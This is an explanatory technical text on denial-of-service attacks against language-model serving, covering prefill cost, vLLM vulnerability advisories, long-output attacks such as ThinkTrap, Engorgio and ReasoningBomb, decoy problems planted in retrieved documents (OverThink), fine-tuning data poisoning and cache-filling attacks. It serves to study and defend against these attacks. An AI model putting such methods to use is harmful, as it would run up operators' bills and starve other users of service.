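The other part is attention, in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. A prompt of length L has about L²/2 such pairs. For each pair, every layer compares two lists of numbers and then adds in a share of a third list, which takes about 4 × width operations, where the width is the number of values that represent a token inside the network. Multiplying by the number of pairs and layers gives a total for prefill of

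operations ≈ 2 × parameters × L + 2 × L² × width × layers

Qwen3-8B, the model from the earlier examples, has about 8 billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and 36 layers. The table gives the results in trillions of operations and the size of each prompt's KV cache at 147 KB per token.

| Prompt length in tokens | Linear part | Attention | Total | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 0.15 GB |
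| 10,000 | 160 | 29 | 189 | 1.5 GB |
| 100,000 | 1,600 | 2,949 | 4,549 | 14.7 GB |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens makes the prompt ten times as long but multiplies the computation by about 24. For short prompts attention hardly matters. The two parts are equal at about 54,000 tokens, and beyond that length attention accounts for most of the work. If a GPU performs 100 trillion useful operations per second, prefill takes about 1.9 seconds for the 10,000-token prompt and 45 seconds for the 100,000-token one. (Qwen3-8B needs its extended context window for the longer prompt.)

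A quota based only on tokens counts ten prompts of 10,000 tokens the same as one prompt of 100,000, but the single long prompt takes 2.4 times as much computation. Capping output doesn't help either, because the model has to finish prefill even if the answer is one word.

Cache memory grows only in proportion to prompt length, but the 100,000-token prompt still takes nearly 60 per cent of the 25 GB pool on the 48 GB card from the earlier examples. A second prompt of the same length would not fit and would cause head-of-line blocking while it waited.

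Chunked prefill spreads the computation over many steps without reducing it. With a budget of 8,192 tokens per step, the 100,000-token prompt takes thirteen steps. Later chunks take longer because their tokens attend to all the tokens before them. The first chunk needs about 150 trillion operations and the twelfth about 590 trillion, so at the same GPU speed the steps lengthen from 1.5 seconds to 5.9.

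Users whose answers are already streaming get one token per step. Chunking gives them 13 tokens during the 45 seconds when their streams would otherwise freeze. At the normal rate of one token every 35 milliseconds, they would get more than a thousand in that time. A budget of 2,048 tokens would give them 49 tokens and keep each step to about 1.5 seconds or less.

If the first 90,000 tokens match text in the prefix cache, the engine has to compute only the last 10,000, but each of those tokens still attends to all the text before it. Processing them takes about 720 trillion operations, or 16 per cent of the computation needed without the cache, though they make up only 10 per cent of the prompt. If one word near the beginning differs from the cached text, the engine has to recompute nearly everything.

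A 100,000-token prompt can also overwrite many of the cached blocks from other users' earlier requests. The engine then has to prefill those conversations again when their next messages arrive, so some of the extra computation happens after the long request has finished.

Zhang and colleagues also describe attackers who avoid caches, for example by repeatedly sending the same complicated query with a small random addition so that the application treats each copy as new. This mainly defeats caches that store whole answers. If the addition comes at the end, the engine can still reuse the cached keys and values for the text before it.

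One suggested way to detect an attack is to watch for a sudden fall in the share of requests that the cache can serve, for example from 40 to 2 per cent, and for many nearly identical prompts. The fall alone doesn't prove an attack, because editing the standard instructions at the start of every prompt would also cause it.

### Attacks before the prompt reaches the model

A prompt can use up a server's processor time even if it never reaches the model. In one attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker submits a 100 MB text file as context for a question. At about four bytes per token, the file contains some 25 million tokens, or about 190 times the extended context window of Qwen3-8B. The server would reject the file but might tokenize all of it first, which would take 20 seconds of processor time if the tokenizer handles 5 MB per second. Zhang and colleagues warn that enough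 of this work can stop the gateway from accepting new requests.

In the same example, the attacker also sends thousands of nonsensical requests per second. If each request carried the file, even a thousand requests would bring in 100 GB of data every second, and the network connection would probably fail long before the tokenizer did. The single large file is the more useful case because an ordinary traffic limit would not stop it.

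A server can reject such a file based on its size in bytes, without tokenizing it. Anthropic's Messages API, which programs use to access Claude, returns an error for any request larger than 32 MB. This limit would stop the file in the example, but 32 MB of plain text is still about 8 million tokens, so the server also needs a token limit.

Published flaws in vLLM show how a single request can block a server before the GPU starts processing it. The API server handles all its connections in an event loop on one thread, so a long computation that doesn't pause delays every other request.

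Tokenizing a large input can block a server's event loop. According to OSV's *GHSA-69j4-grxj-j64p* (2025), a GitHub advisory listed in a public vulnerability database, vLLM did not properly check certain options that callers could set. A caller could use them to make the server tokenize text directly on the event loop. If the input was large enough, every other request had to wait until the tokenizer finished.

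This is starvation because the GPU may have plenty of free capacity, but new requests can't get through the API server to reach it. Requests already on the GPU are affected too, because the API server has to deliver their tokens. The advisory proposed locking the setting or checking callers' options before using them. The flaw affected versions from 0.5.5 until the developers fixed it in 0.11.1.

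Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62426*, which covers the same flaw, notes that the attacker had to be authenticated. This requirement offers less protection than it may appear to, because vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, lists tokenization among several functions that remain open to anyone who can reach the server, even when the operator has set an API key. The guide recommends putting vLLM behind a reverse proxy, a separate server that passes on only the kinds of request the operator allows.

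A short request can also cause this kind of damage. vLLM lets callers ask for several alternative answers to the same prompt, and before version 0.19.0 it did not limit how many. OSV's *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528* explains that if a caller asked for an enormous number, the server copied the request once for each answer before the request reached the scheduler's queue. The copying blocked the event loop, which starved other requests, and then exhausted main memory until the operating system killed the process. The advisory does not report an attack on a live service.

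vLLM now rejects a request for more than 16,384 answers before it reaches the engine, and vLLM suggests that public services lower the limit to something like 64 or 128. The default is high enough to leave a lot of room for abuse. At 300 tokens each, 16,384 answers would come to 4.9 million tokens from one request.

The new limit also left a similar attack possible. One request to vLLM can contain a list of prompts, and each prompt becomes its own request inside the engine. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3704* (2026) explains that vLLM limited the tokens in each prompt but not the number of prompts in the list. A user could therefore send a very long list of very short prompts and take up memory, scheduling time and places in the engine that other tenants needed. The entry recommends limiting the number of prompts before the server expands the list, and gives 0.26.0 as the first fixed version.

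Another flaw involved checking a file's size too late. vLLM's speech-to-text service limited audio files to 25 MB by default, but according to Debian's *CVE-2026-55646*, versions 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 read the entire upload into memory before checking its size. The server still rejected oversized files, but loading one could use enough memory to crash the process first. Version 0.24.0 fixed this.

Checking a prompt's size in bytes isn't always enough, because a small request can expand in memory. One entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* concerns settings that control how many video frames the server takes. Adding 74 bytes to a request raised the API server's peak memory use from about 2.4 GB to 14.3 GB. Compressed audio can expand too. vLLM therefore has separate limits on the size of a downloaded file, the number of pixels in an image, and the length and memory size of decoded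 audio.

An admission cap is a limit that a stage applies before doing the work. In these cases, the limit was missing, came after the resource-intensive step, or measured something other than what determined resource use. The flaws were in vLLM's code, so other serving engines may not share them, but any server that accepts text and media from strangers must do the same kinds of work before it can run the model.

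### OWASP's overflow examples

OWASP's 2023 list of risks has four examples that involve long inputs. One is "continuous input overflow", in which an attacker sends a stream of text that exceeds the context window. OWASP writes that this makes the model use excessive computing resources. Another is "repetitive long inputs", in which the attacker repeatedly sends inputs that each exceed the context window.

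OWASP's description of context overflow is accurate for an application that truncates overlong prompts, but not for a server that rejects them, because rejected prompts never reach the model. An attacker can still load the server's network and tokenizer, but each attempt uses far fewer resources than a long prefill. Truncation turns any overlong prompt into one that exactly fills the available space, which is the most compute-intensive prompt the model can accept. An application that truncates prompts can therefore be easier to overload than one that returns an error.

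"Recursive context expansion" is harder to match to any real mechanism. OWASP describes an input that forces the model to keep expanding its context window, but explains in the same entry that the model's architecture fixes the window's size. The history that an agent resends on each turn can grow, however, and a check on the user's original prompt would not catch that.

The most serious of the four is the "variable-length input flood", in which many inputs of different lengths come right up to the limit. These prompts pass the length check but take the most resources to process. OWASP says the attack exploits inefficiencies in handling inputs of different lengths, which is partly out of date because engines with continuous batching and paged memory have removed much of that waste. The flood would still work on a perfectly efficient engine, because answering each prompt requires prefill and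 cache memory.

OWASP's 2025 list keeps continuous input overflow and the variable-length flood but drops the other two. It adds a scenario in which an unusually large input uses up memory and processor time and may crash the system. This scenario describes the vLLM flaws better than any of the 2023 overflow examples because it doesn't assume that the text reaches the model.

The 2023 entry recommends strict input limits based on the model's context window. A limit equal to the window stops only prompts that the model would have rejected anyway. Setting it lower, according to what the application needs, also reduces the computation that a permitted prompt can require. For Qwen3-8B, lowering the limit from the extended window of 131,072 tokens to 8,000 cuts the length of the longest permitted prompt by a factor of about 16 and its prefill computation by a factor of nearly 50.

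## Prompts that force very long outputs

An input limit of 8,000 tokens does not prevent a 20-token prompt from producing a 32,000-token answer, because the answer's length can't be measured until the model has written it. The provider sets the maximum answer length, and the prompt's wording influences how close the model comes to it.

At every decoding step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including the end-of-sequence token. Suppose the probability of stopping is the same number p at every step. The average answer then has 1/p tokens. If p is 0.002, answers average 500 tokens, and only about one in 3,600 passes 4,096 tokens. If a prompt lowers p to 0.0001, about two in three pass that length. The calculation is only approximate, because real stopping probabilities rise at the end of a sentence and fall in the middle of one, but it shows that an attacker can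 get a very long answer from a tiny absolute change in the probability of stopping.

A long answer also occupies a server for longer than a prompt of the same length. For Qwen3-8B on the 48 GB card from the earlier examples, 32,000 tokens take up 4.7 GB of KV cache whether they come from the user or the model. Prefill processes a prompt of that length in about 8 seconds. Generating an answer of that length takes about the same amount of arithmetic but spreads it over 32,000 decoding steps, which take more than 18 minutes at the normal rate of 34.78 milliseconds each.

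Reasoning models give attackers another way to lengthen outputs, because they write out intermediate steps before the answer and the number of steps depends on the problem. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) approximates the provider's cost as proportional to the total number of prompt, reasoning and answer tokens. On hard problems the reasoning can be much longer than the answer, and the provider bears the extra cost if the subscriber pays a flat monthly fee.

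Researchers worked on such attacks before chatbots became common. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs designed to raise a neural network's energy use and latency. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea's spread to machine translation, where TranSlowDown (2021) and NMTSloth (2022) made tiny changes to a sentence that delayed the end-of-sequence token and pushed translations towards the maximum length. Gu and colleagues list NICGSlowDown, which applied the approach to image captions in 2022. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these older methods mostly fail on current language models. The original sponge examples exploited a component that today's chatbot models lack, and misspellings have less effect because modern tokenizers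 break unfamiliar words into known pieces.

### ThinkTrap

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with only an ordinary customer's access. The attacker can send text and count the tokens that come back, but can't see the model's weights or the probabilities it assigns to tokens. The attacker also pays for the tokens used to search for a good prompt, so the search has to be cheap.

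The search scores each candidate prompt by the length of the model's reply. It represents each prompt as a short list of numbers, converts the list into real tokens and sends them to the model. It then tries new candidates similar to the ones that drew the longest replies. The short list makes the search practical, because a full numerical description of a 100-token prompt for a large model has more than 400,000 numbers, far too many to explore by trial and error.

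Li and colleagues searched for such prompts on eight models in the summer of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using prompts of 20 tokens and a limit of 4,096 output tokens. For four of the models, the search used 10,000 tokens to find a prompt whose output reached the limit. For the others, it used up to 100,000. The examples they give cost between 2 and 44 cents at the prices of the time.

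A budget of 10,000 tokens covers only two full-length answers, so some of these models must have been easy to push to 4,096 tokens. That limit is low for a reasoning model. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) found that three reasoning models used an average of 8,923 reasoning tokens on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, without any attack. A 20-token prompt can draw out a long reply, but a model that reaches 4,096 tokens might still have stopped on its own later.

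The prompts also transferred poorly. When Li and colleagues tried prompts optimized for one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on other models, including larger ones from the same family, most answers stayed under 800 tokens. The prompts worked better on models fine-tuned on the same data. An attacker would therefore usually need a separate search for each target, though each search takes little compute. The attack failed altogether on Llama 2 and other early models. Li and colleagues attribute this to those models' inability to write long answers.

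Li and colleagues measured the prompts' effect on a service by attacking their own machines. On a server with 16 of Huawei's Ascend processors, five malicious prompts a minute cut throughput to as little as 1 per cent of its original level and raised latency by up to 100 times. In extreme cases the service failed completely. Their conference slides list the rate as 5 to 10 prompts a minute and the latency as time to first token. All the load tests ran on private or university machines. Commercial services received only a limited number of trial queries, although the conference abstract mentions the 1 per cent figure just after the tests on those services.

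The detailed measurements come from a much smaller server with four RTX 2080 Ti cards, which are consumer GPUs with 11 GB of memory each. It ran an 8-billion-parameter model with the Transformers library, a general toolkit rather than a dedicated serving engine like vLLM. Li and colleagues sent it 100 malicious prompts at ten a minute, with an output limit of 32,768 tokens. They do not state a batch size, which makes the results harder to compare with those from other servers.

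Latency climbed steadily until about the fortieth prompt, then a little more slowly. Li and colleagues infer that each prompt kept the server computing for around four minutes. At ten prompts a minute, forty answers would be in progress when the first one finished. Each unfinished answer keeps its KV cache in memory, so memory use rose from at most 4 GB per card to 8 GB on the fullest card after 80 prompts. Requests then began to fail or time out.

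They repeated the test with shorter output limits. A limit of 1,024 tokens barely helped, the service still slowed markedly at 256, and it stayed stable only at 128. These results suggest that the server had very little capacity, since ten 256-token answers a minute come to only about 43 tokens a second. The Qwen3-8B server in the earlier examples produces about 29 tokens a second for one user and more than 1,000 a second for forty users together.

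If 43 tokens a second was enough to slow the small server, ten ordinary questions a minute with answers of that length would have slowed it too. The experiment is good evidence of how unfinished answers pile up, but it is weaker support for claims about a large provider. The 16-processor server is more like a large provider's, but Li and colleagues describe that test only briefly.

### Other ways to delay the end

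In Engorgio, an attack by Dong and colleagues, the attacker has a complete copy of the model and uses its weights to calculate how changes to the prompt affect the probability of the end-of-sequence token. The attacker then adjusts the prompt to lower that probability at every position in the output. On 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, 32-token prompts made outputs roughly 2 to 13 times as long as normal.

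The effect depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token and that API users can often choose. When Dong and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.7, the average output length for a model called Samantha fell from 944 tokens to 406. Many of the answers were then brief expressions of confusion, since the prompts are not coherent text. Li and colleagues found the opposite with ThinkTrap, where higher temperatures produced longer answers.

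LoopLLM searches for prompts that make a model repeat itself. According to the *Resource Consumption Threats* survey, it guides this search using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Entropy is very low when a model repeats itself, because the text so far makes the next token almost certain. *LoopGuard* (2026), which covers ways to break such loops, describes them as self-reinforcing. Each repetition makes another more likely, so the model can keep repeating itself until it reaches the output limit.

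*Crabs*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, presents AutoDoS, an attack that needs no access to the model's internals. AutoDoS expands a simple question into a tree of subquestions and writes a prompt that leads the model to answer all of them at length. Unlike a loop, the answer stays on the subject, but it contains far more than anyone needs. *Crabs* reports that the prompts transferred well in tests on at least 11 models, which sets the attack apart from ThinkTrap. Its best-known result is a more than 250-fold increase in latency.

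AutoDoS and LoopLLM both target models that answer without a separate reasoning phase. *RECUR* (2026) uses questions with counterfactual premises to make a reasoning model reflect repeatedly, so that the loop forms in its reasoning. To compare this attack with AutoDoS and LoopLLM, *RECUR* had to apply their prompts to a reasoning model.

ReasoningBomb also targets reasoning, but avoids obvious loops. Liu and colleagues point out that searches like ThinkTrap's can only measure an answer's length once it is finished, so each trial takes longer as the search improves. They instead trained a small network to predict, in a fraction of a millisecond, the length of the reasoning from a model's internal state. Using these predictions as a reward, they trained another language model to write short, natural-sounding problems that lead to very long reasoning. The attacker needs access to an open model's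 internals for the training, but can then send the finished prompts to closed models.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. It produced an average of 18,759 output tokens, 6 to 7 times as many as harmless queries did, so the harmless queries must have averaged roughly 2,700 to 3,100.

Kumar and colleagues' OverThink attack plants a decoy problem in a web page or document that an application is likely to retrieve, so the attacker never needs to send a request. When a user asks a question, the model reads the planted text, generates thousands of reasoning tokens on the decoy, and then answers the user's question correctly. Because the answer is correct and most providers hide the reasoning, often only the application's owner can notice anything wrong, from the bill. Kumar and colleagues cite a price of $270 per million output tokens for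 GPT-5.5 Pro. At that price, 20,000 extra reasoning tokens add $5.40 to a single question.

An ordinary number puzzle used as a decoy took the three reasoning models an average of 21,080 tokens, more than twice as many as the olympiad problems, which people would find harder. Decoys in the retrieved text increased reasoning tokens by a factor of 46 on SQuAD, where an accompanying passage contains the answers. They increased them by a factor of 13 on FreshQA, which tests factual knowledge, and 12 on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries and other multi-step problems. Decoys in files read by coding agents increased reasoning by up to 17 times.

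An attacker who can contribute training data can make a model prone to long answers before anyone uses it. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024), one malicious example among ten was enough to compromise two commercial models during fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. The attack cost less than a dollar. When a later request matched the format of the malicious example, the answer grew from an average of 536.6 tokens to the limit of 16,384. With a counting format, changing the number in the request sometimes kept the answer below the limit, so the effect depends partly on how closely the request resembles the training example.

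### Ordinary requests for too much text

Each of these attacks requires a search, training or planted text. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) tests how much text a model will write in response to a plain request. It uses nine kinds of prompt, such as demands for thousands of items, requests for the full text of a public-domain book, and requests for stories with no stated end. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 100 prompts of each kind four times, with an output limit of 5,000 tokens. For comparison, the models also answered 100 ordinary prompts from a public collection of conversations.

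All nine models wrote longer answers to the BenchOverflow prompts than to the ordinary ones. Answers reached the limit most often when the prompt named an extreme length or asked for content that takes unusually many tokens to write, such as long lists of numbers spelled out in words. Role-play and requests to convert a document into another format lengthened answers less. Most models gave answers of similar length when they received the same prompt again, but answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-8B and two Llama models sometimes varied by more than a thousand tokens.

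Refusals didn't reliably keep answers short. When prompts asked for every member of a vast category, the models refused between 45 and 93 per cent of the time, usually in under a thousand tokens. When prompts specified an extreme length, several models first apologised that the task was too long, then wrote thousands of tokens anyway. Feiglin and colleagues call these "continued refusals". A provider that counted refusals as successful defences would overestimate its protection.

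Asking a model for a longer output has not always worked. Dong and colleagues tested such requests as one of their comparisons, and most of their fine-tuned models didn't write more. Samantha's average output fell from 314 tokens to 173 when its limit was 4,096. The two studies used different prompts, so they don't measure a trend directly, but ThinkTrap's failure on Llama 2 also suggests one. Developers have since trained models to write long, complete answers because users want them, and anyone can now get more text than they need by asking for it.

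Attacks that use these prompts are also hard to distinguish from normal use, because a teacher who wants a thousand quiz questions and an attacker who wants to waste computing time can send the same request.

### Why the factors cannot be ranked

The reported factors of 250 for AutoDoS and 6 or 7 for ReasoningBomb are not directly comparable. The studies measured different quantities, and several of the reported factors depend as much on a setting the experimenter chose as on the attack.

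Suppose a question normally gets a 500-token answer and the service allows 32,000 tokens. A prompt that keeps the model writing until the limit has an amplification factor of 32,000/500 = 64. If the experimenter sets the limit at 8,000, the same prompt on the same model has a factor of 16. Any attack that reaches the limit gets the highest possible factor, which is the output limit divided by the length of a normal answer. Neither number depends on the attack, so the factor can't be used to compare attacks that always reach the limit.

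Engorgio's results illustrate this. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the attack raised Samantha's average length from 232 tokens to 944, a factor of about 4. With a limit of 4,096, the average rose from 314 to 3,952, a factor of nearly 13. The upper end of the range from 2 to 13 therefore comes from the experiment with the higher limit. Another model, LLaMA-2-7B, reached its limit of 1,024 on every attempt, so the attack could not have done better, yet the factor was only 1.25. This model had not been fine-tuned to give short answers, and it already averaged 819 tokens on normal prompts. (Dong and colleagues include the prompt in these lengths, which makes little difference at 32 tokens.)

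The poisoning result has the same form, since 16,384 divided by 536.6 is about 31. In BenchOverflow, GPT-5 averaged 1,933 tokens on ordinary prompts and Claude Sonnet averaged 310, so the 5,000-token limit also capped amplification, at about 2.6 for GPT-5 and 16 for Claude Sonnet. By this measure GPT-5 looks six times as resistant, but only because its ordinary responses are longer. An attack that reached the limit would make the operator pay for 5,000 output tokens with either model.

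OverThink's factors follow a different formula, because a decoy adds a roughly fixed amount of reasoning to what the question already needs. If a decoy adds D tokens to a question that normally takes N, the factor is 1 + D/N. A decoy that adds 9,000 tokens multiplies the total by 46 if the question normally takes 200 tokens, but only by 13 if it takes 750. The gap between SQuAD and FreshQA could therefore arise even if the decoys add the same number of tokens, because one set of questions is easier.

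The attack in ReasoningBomb produced outputs 6 to 7 times as long as those for harmless queries and 286.7 times as long as the attack prompts. The second ratio shows how little an attacker has to send, but even an ordinary 20-token question with a 500-token answer has a ratio of 25.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Reported factor | What the factor compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkTrap | The prompt | Up to 100 | Time to first token on a private server, during and before the attack |
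| Engorgio | The prompt, with full access to the model | 2 to 13 | Length with attack prompts and normal ones |
| AutoDoS | The prompt | Over 250 | Latency under attack and in normal use |
| OverThink | Text the application retrieves | 12 to 46 | Reasoning tokens with and without a decoy |
| ReasoningBomb | The prompt | 6 to 7 | Output tokens for attack prompts and harmless ones |
| ReasoningBomb | The prompt | 286.7 | Output tokens and prompt tokens of the same request |
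| Poisoned training data | One fine-tuning example | About 31 | Answer length at the limit and before the attack |

Latency depends on the hardware, other traffic and how full the cache is, so it can rise much more than the number of tokens does. ThinkTrap reports a 100-fold increase in time to first token, which reflects the wait behind other requests rather than the length of any answer.

The number of output tokens per request is more informative than a ratio for comparing attacks, provided the study also states the token limit and how often answers reached it. Feiglin and colleagues report the share of answers longer than 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, which distinguishes an attack that often hits the limit from one that moderately lengthens every answer. But a test with a 5,000-token limit can't show whether an answer would have stopped at 5,100 tokens or continued to 50,000.

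### The attacker's request and other people's

The token counts show that a short prompt, a planted document or a single training example can make one answer many times longer than usual. At $10 per million output tokens, an answer of 32,000 tokens costs an application's owner 32 cents, compared with half a cent for an answer of 500. An attacker therefore needs only free access to the application to run up the owner's bill, an attack known as denial of wallet.

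Delays to other users are harder to infer. Liu and colleagues approached the question with a simulation in which 10 per cent of requests were malicious and the output limit was 32,000 tokens. The malicious requests took 64.3 per cent of the computing time, and the throughput of legitimate requests fell by roughly half. For a tenth of the traffic to take that share, each malicious request must use about 16 times as much computing time as a legitimate one:

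0.1 × 16 / (0.1 × 16 + 0.9) = 0.64

This is well over twice the factor of 6 to 7 they report for tokens. At a factor of 6.5, the malicious share would be 42 per cent, so the simulated damage depends heavily on the length of the legitimate requests.

On a real server, the delay to other users also depends on spare capacity and scheduling, so it can't be predicted from the attacker's token count alone. The 48 GB card has room for only five 32,000-token answers, but one such answer would hardly slow other users if the server were otherwise quiet. Dong and colleagues did find longer queues for other clients on small rented servers, and Li and colleagues found the same on their own servers.

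## Full caches and overloaded experts in the serving system

A malicious request delays other users only if it takes something they need, such as a slot in the batch, room in the KV cache or time on a particular GPU. Fill and Squeeze, an attack by Wang and colleagues, fills the KV cache and keeps it full. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead describes an attack that overloads a few of the GPUs running a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts.

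### Long answers on a server with memory to spare

Wang and colleagues first tested whether long answers alone slow down other users. They ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM on one 48 GB L40S card, the same set-up as in the earlier examples, with a batch size of 16. Between 50 and 75 per cent of the requests came from LoopLLM, the attack that makes a model repeat itself until it reaches the output limit.

The effect on other users was small. Their TTFT rose by only about 3 to 5.7 per cent, which is less than a hundredth of a second if it normally takes 0.15 seconds. Their TPOT rose by about 5 milliseconds, or roughly 7 per cent. (Those two numbers imply a normal TPOT of about 70 milliseconds, twice the figure in the main experiments, so the tests probably ran under different loads.)

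Continuous batching explains most of this, because a long answer occupies only one of the sixteen slots and short requests can use the other fifteen. An ordinary 300-token answer takes 10.5 seconds, so sixteen slots can serve about 91 a minute and fifteen can serve about 86. If attackers held twelve slots, the other four could still serve about 23 a minute, and waits would stay short as long as requests arrived well below that rate.

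Wang and colleagues also derive that one malicious request raises another user's expected TTFT by at most the malicious request's prefill time divided by the batch size. With a prefill of 100 milliseconds and a batch size of 16, the limit is 6.25 milliseconds, however long the malicious answer becomes.

The derivation covers only one malicious request and assumes that memory is available and the server is less than about 94 per cent busy. Sixteen long answers at once would fill all sixteen slots, so the next request would have to wait even if most of the memory were empty.

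TPOT rose slightly because each step read a fuller cache, which continuous batching can't prevent. Operations that don't use the cache took about the same time as before.

The test probably never filled the cache. The card has room for about 170,000 tokens, so sixteen requests would have to average more than 10,600 tokens each to use it all.

### What changes when the cache is full

Five requests of 32,000 tokens each take up 160,000 of those 170,000 tokens, leaving room for 10,000. Suppose the next request in the queue has a 12,000-token report attached, and behind it are forty questions of 200 tokens each. The questions need only 8,000 tokens in total and would all fit, but vLLM stops at the first request that doesn't fit, so none of them can start.

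The report is waiting because the memory pool is nearly exhausted. Enough memory is free for the questions, but the queue rule keeps them from using it, so they are starved.

Five long requests block the queue only briefly. Qwen3-8B's native context window is 32,768 tokens, so each answer has to end within 768 more steps, or about 27 seconds at the normal rate. To keep the queue blocked, an attacker has to keep sending long requests, which wait in the same queue as everyone else's.

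Preemption can block the queue for longer. Suppose five malicious answers of 30,000 tokens each and a legitimate user's 20,000-token conversation are running and together fill the cache. At the next step, vLLM evicts the newest request. If that is the legitimate conversation, it goes to the front of the waiting queue.

The conversation now needs room for slightly more than 20,000 tokens. The eviction freed 20,000, and the five answers use up five more tokens at every step. If all five answers run to the end of the context window, the conversation can't resume for another 2,768 steps, or about 96 seconds. Space for at least 6,160 tokens stays free throughout that time, but a new 200-token question can't use it because the evicted conversation is ahead of it in the queue.

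When the conversation resumes, rebuilding its cache takes about 440 trillion operations, or 4.4 seconds at the speed assumed in the earlier examples.

Fill and Squeeze is designed to cause both of these states. "Fill" uses up the cache so that the queue stops moving, and "squeeze" adds just enough load to make the scheduler preempt requests repeatedly. Wang and colleagues call the second state thrashing, because the server keeps discarding work and redoing it.

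Once the cache is nearly full, one more 16-token block may be enough to trigger a preemption that makes the server recompute 20,000 tokens. But the attacker first has to pay for the tokens that fill the cache. In this example the five answers hold 150,000 tokens, which cost 22.5 cents at $1.50 per million. vLLM also evicts the newest requests first, and those may be the attacker's own.

Chunked prefill doesn't prevent long prompts from filling the cache, because a prompt processed in chunks ends up taking as much cache as one processed all at once.

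### How long Fill and Squeeze made people wait

Wang and colleagues compared Fill and Squeeze with Engorgio, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack, another attack that lengthens a model's reasoning. They sent the three earlier attacks at fixed intervals, regardless of the server's state. Fill and Squeeze can use any prompt that produces a long answer, so the team tested it with plain requests for long text and with ExtendAttack's prompts. The table gives ordinary users' mean TTFT in seconds, on vLLM with one card.

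| Model | No attack | Most damaging earlier attack | Fill and Squeeze, plain requests | Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

The paper's abstract reports that TTFT rose by a factor of 75 to 742. This range covers Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, and compares plain-request Fill and Squeeze with no attack. The DeepSeek model's factor of 68 falls just below it.

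The introduction gives a factor of 20 to 280 for Fill and Squeeze over earlier attacks, but the factor depends on which earlier attack is the baseline. Compared with the most damaging earlier attack on each model, the stronger version of Fill and Squeeze produced waits about 20 times as long on Qwen3-8B, 10 times as long on Gemma3-12B and 1.2 times as long on the DeepSeek model. Factors in the hundreds are possible only against an attack that had almost no effect, such as Engorgio, which left Qwen3-8B's time to first token at 0.12 seconds. Gu and colleagues list the 20 to 280 range in a table whose notes describe every factor as relative to normal operation, but this range is relative to the earlier attacks.

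The waits in seconds are easier to interpret, but the averages hide how uneven they were. On Qwen3-8B, plain-request Fill and Squeeze produced a mean wait of 11 seconds and a 99th percentile of 400 seconds. The slowest one per cent of requests therefore contributed at least 4 of the 11 seconds, and the rest waited about 7 seconds or less on average. On Gemma3-12B, the mean was 98 seconds and the 99th percentile 168, so the delay was probably much more widespread.

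Gemma3-12B's size may help explain this. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 24 GB of the 43.2 GB available to vLLM, compared with 16.4 GB for Qwen3-8B, which leaves less room for the cache.

The blocked queue raised TTFT by a larger factor for short requests. On Qwen3-8B, plain-request Fill and Squeeze raised TTFT about 76-fold when the ordinary traffic consisted of short instructions and 41-fold when it consisted of longer conversations. TPOT rose 5.6-fold with the short instructions and 7.3-fold with the conversations, whose longer answers spend more time exposed to the slowdown.

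Gu and colleagues are right to limit the negative finding to the configurations they evaluated. LoopLLM barely affected other users in the first test, but in the main experiment it raised Qwen3-8B's mean TTFT twelvefold and caused 1,104 preemptions. An attack designed only to produce long answers can therefore also fill the cache.

The number of preemptions is a poor measure of an attack's harm. Plain-request Fill and Squeeze caused 618 preemptions on Qwen3-8B, far fewer than LoopLLM, but mean TTFT under it was six times as high. In a separate test of the attack's parts, filling the cache without the squeeze stage caused 854 preemptions and a mean TTFT of 3.57 seconds, while the full attack caused 268 preemptions and a mean TTFT of 12.12 seconds. Running only the squeeze stage on an otherwise idle server caused no preemptions or delay.

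The attacks cost very little. At $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, a run of plain-request Fill and Squeeze on Qwen3-8B cost 75 cents for 180 requests. With ExtendAttack's prompts it cost 42 cents for 73 requests, compared with 80 cents for LoopLLM and $1.18 for Engorgio. The savings of 30 to 40 per cent claimed in the abstract were not universal. On the DeepSeek model, the stronger version of Fill and Squeeze cost 86 cents and ExtendAttack alone cost 85. These figures cover the tokens in a run but not the cost of preparing the attack.

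Ordinary traffic can make the attack cheaper by taking up much of the cache. When Wang and colleagues imitated traffic patterns from a real service, the attack cost about 40 per cent less at busy times.

### Other engines, larger servers and shorter answers

SGLang, another open-source serving engine, is in some respects easier to block than vLLM. When it admits a request, it reserves room for the answer's future tokens, up to 4,096 per request. If an SGLang server had room for 170,000 tokens, 42 requests that each allowed answers of at least 4,096 tokens would reserve all of it, even if the server had generated only a few words for each. New requests would then have to wait while most of the memory was still empty.

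This makes ordinary long-output attacks much more harmful. Engorgio had no measurable effect on the TTFT of Gemma3-12B in vLLM, but in SGLang it raised the mean to 201 seconds. Fill and Squeeze raised it to 212 seconds at almost the same cost, and LoopLLM raised it to 267 seconds. The finding that long answers mostly slow down their own sender therefore doesn't hold for every engine with continuous batching.

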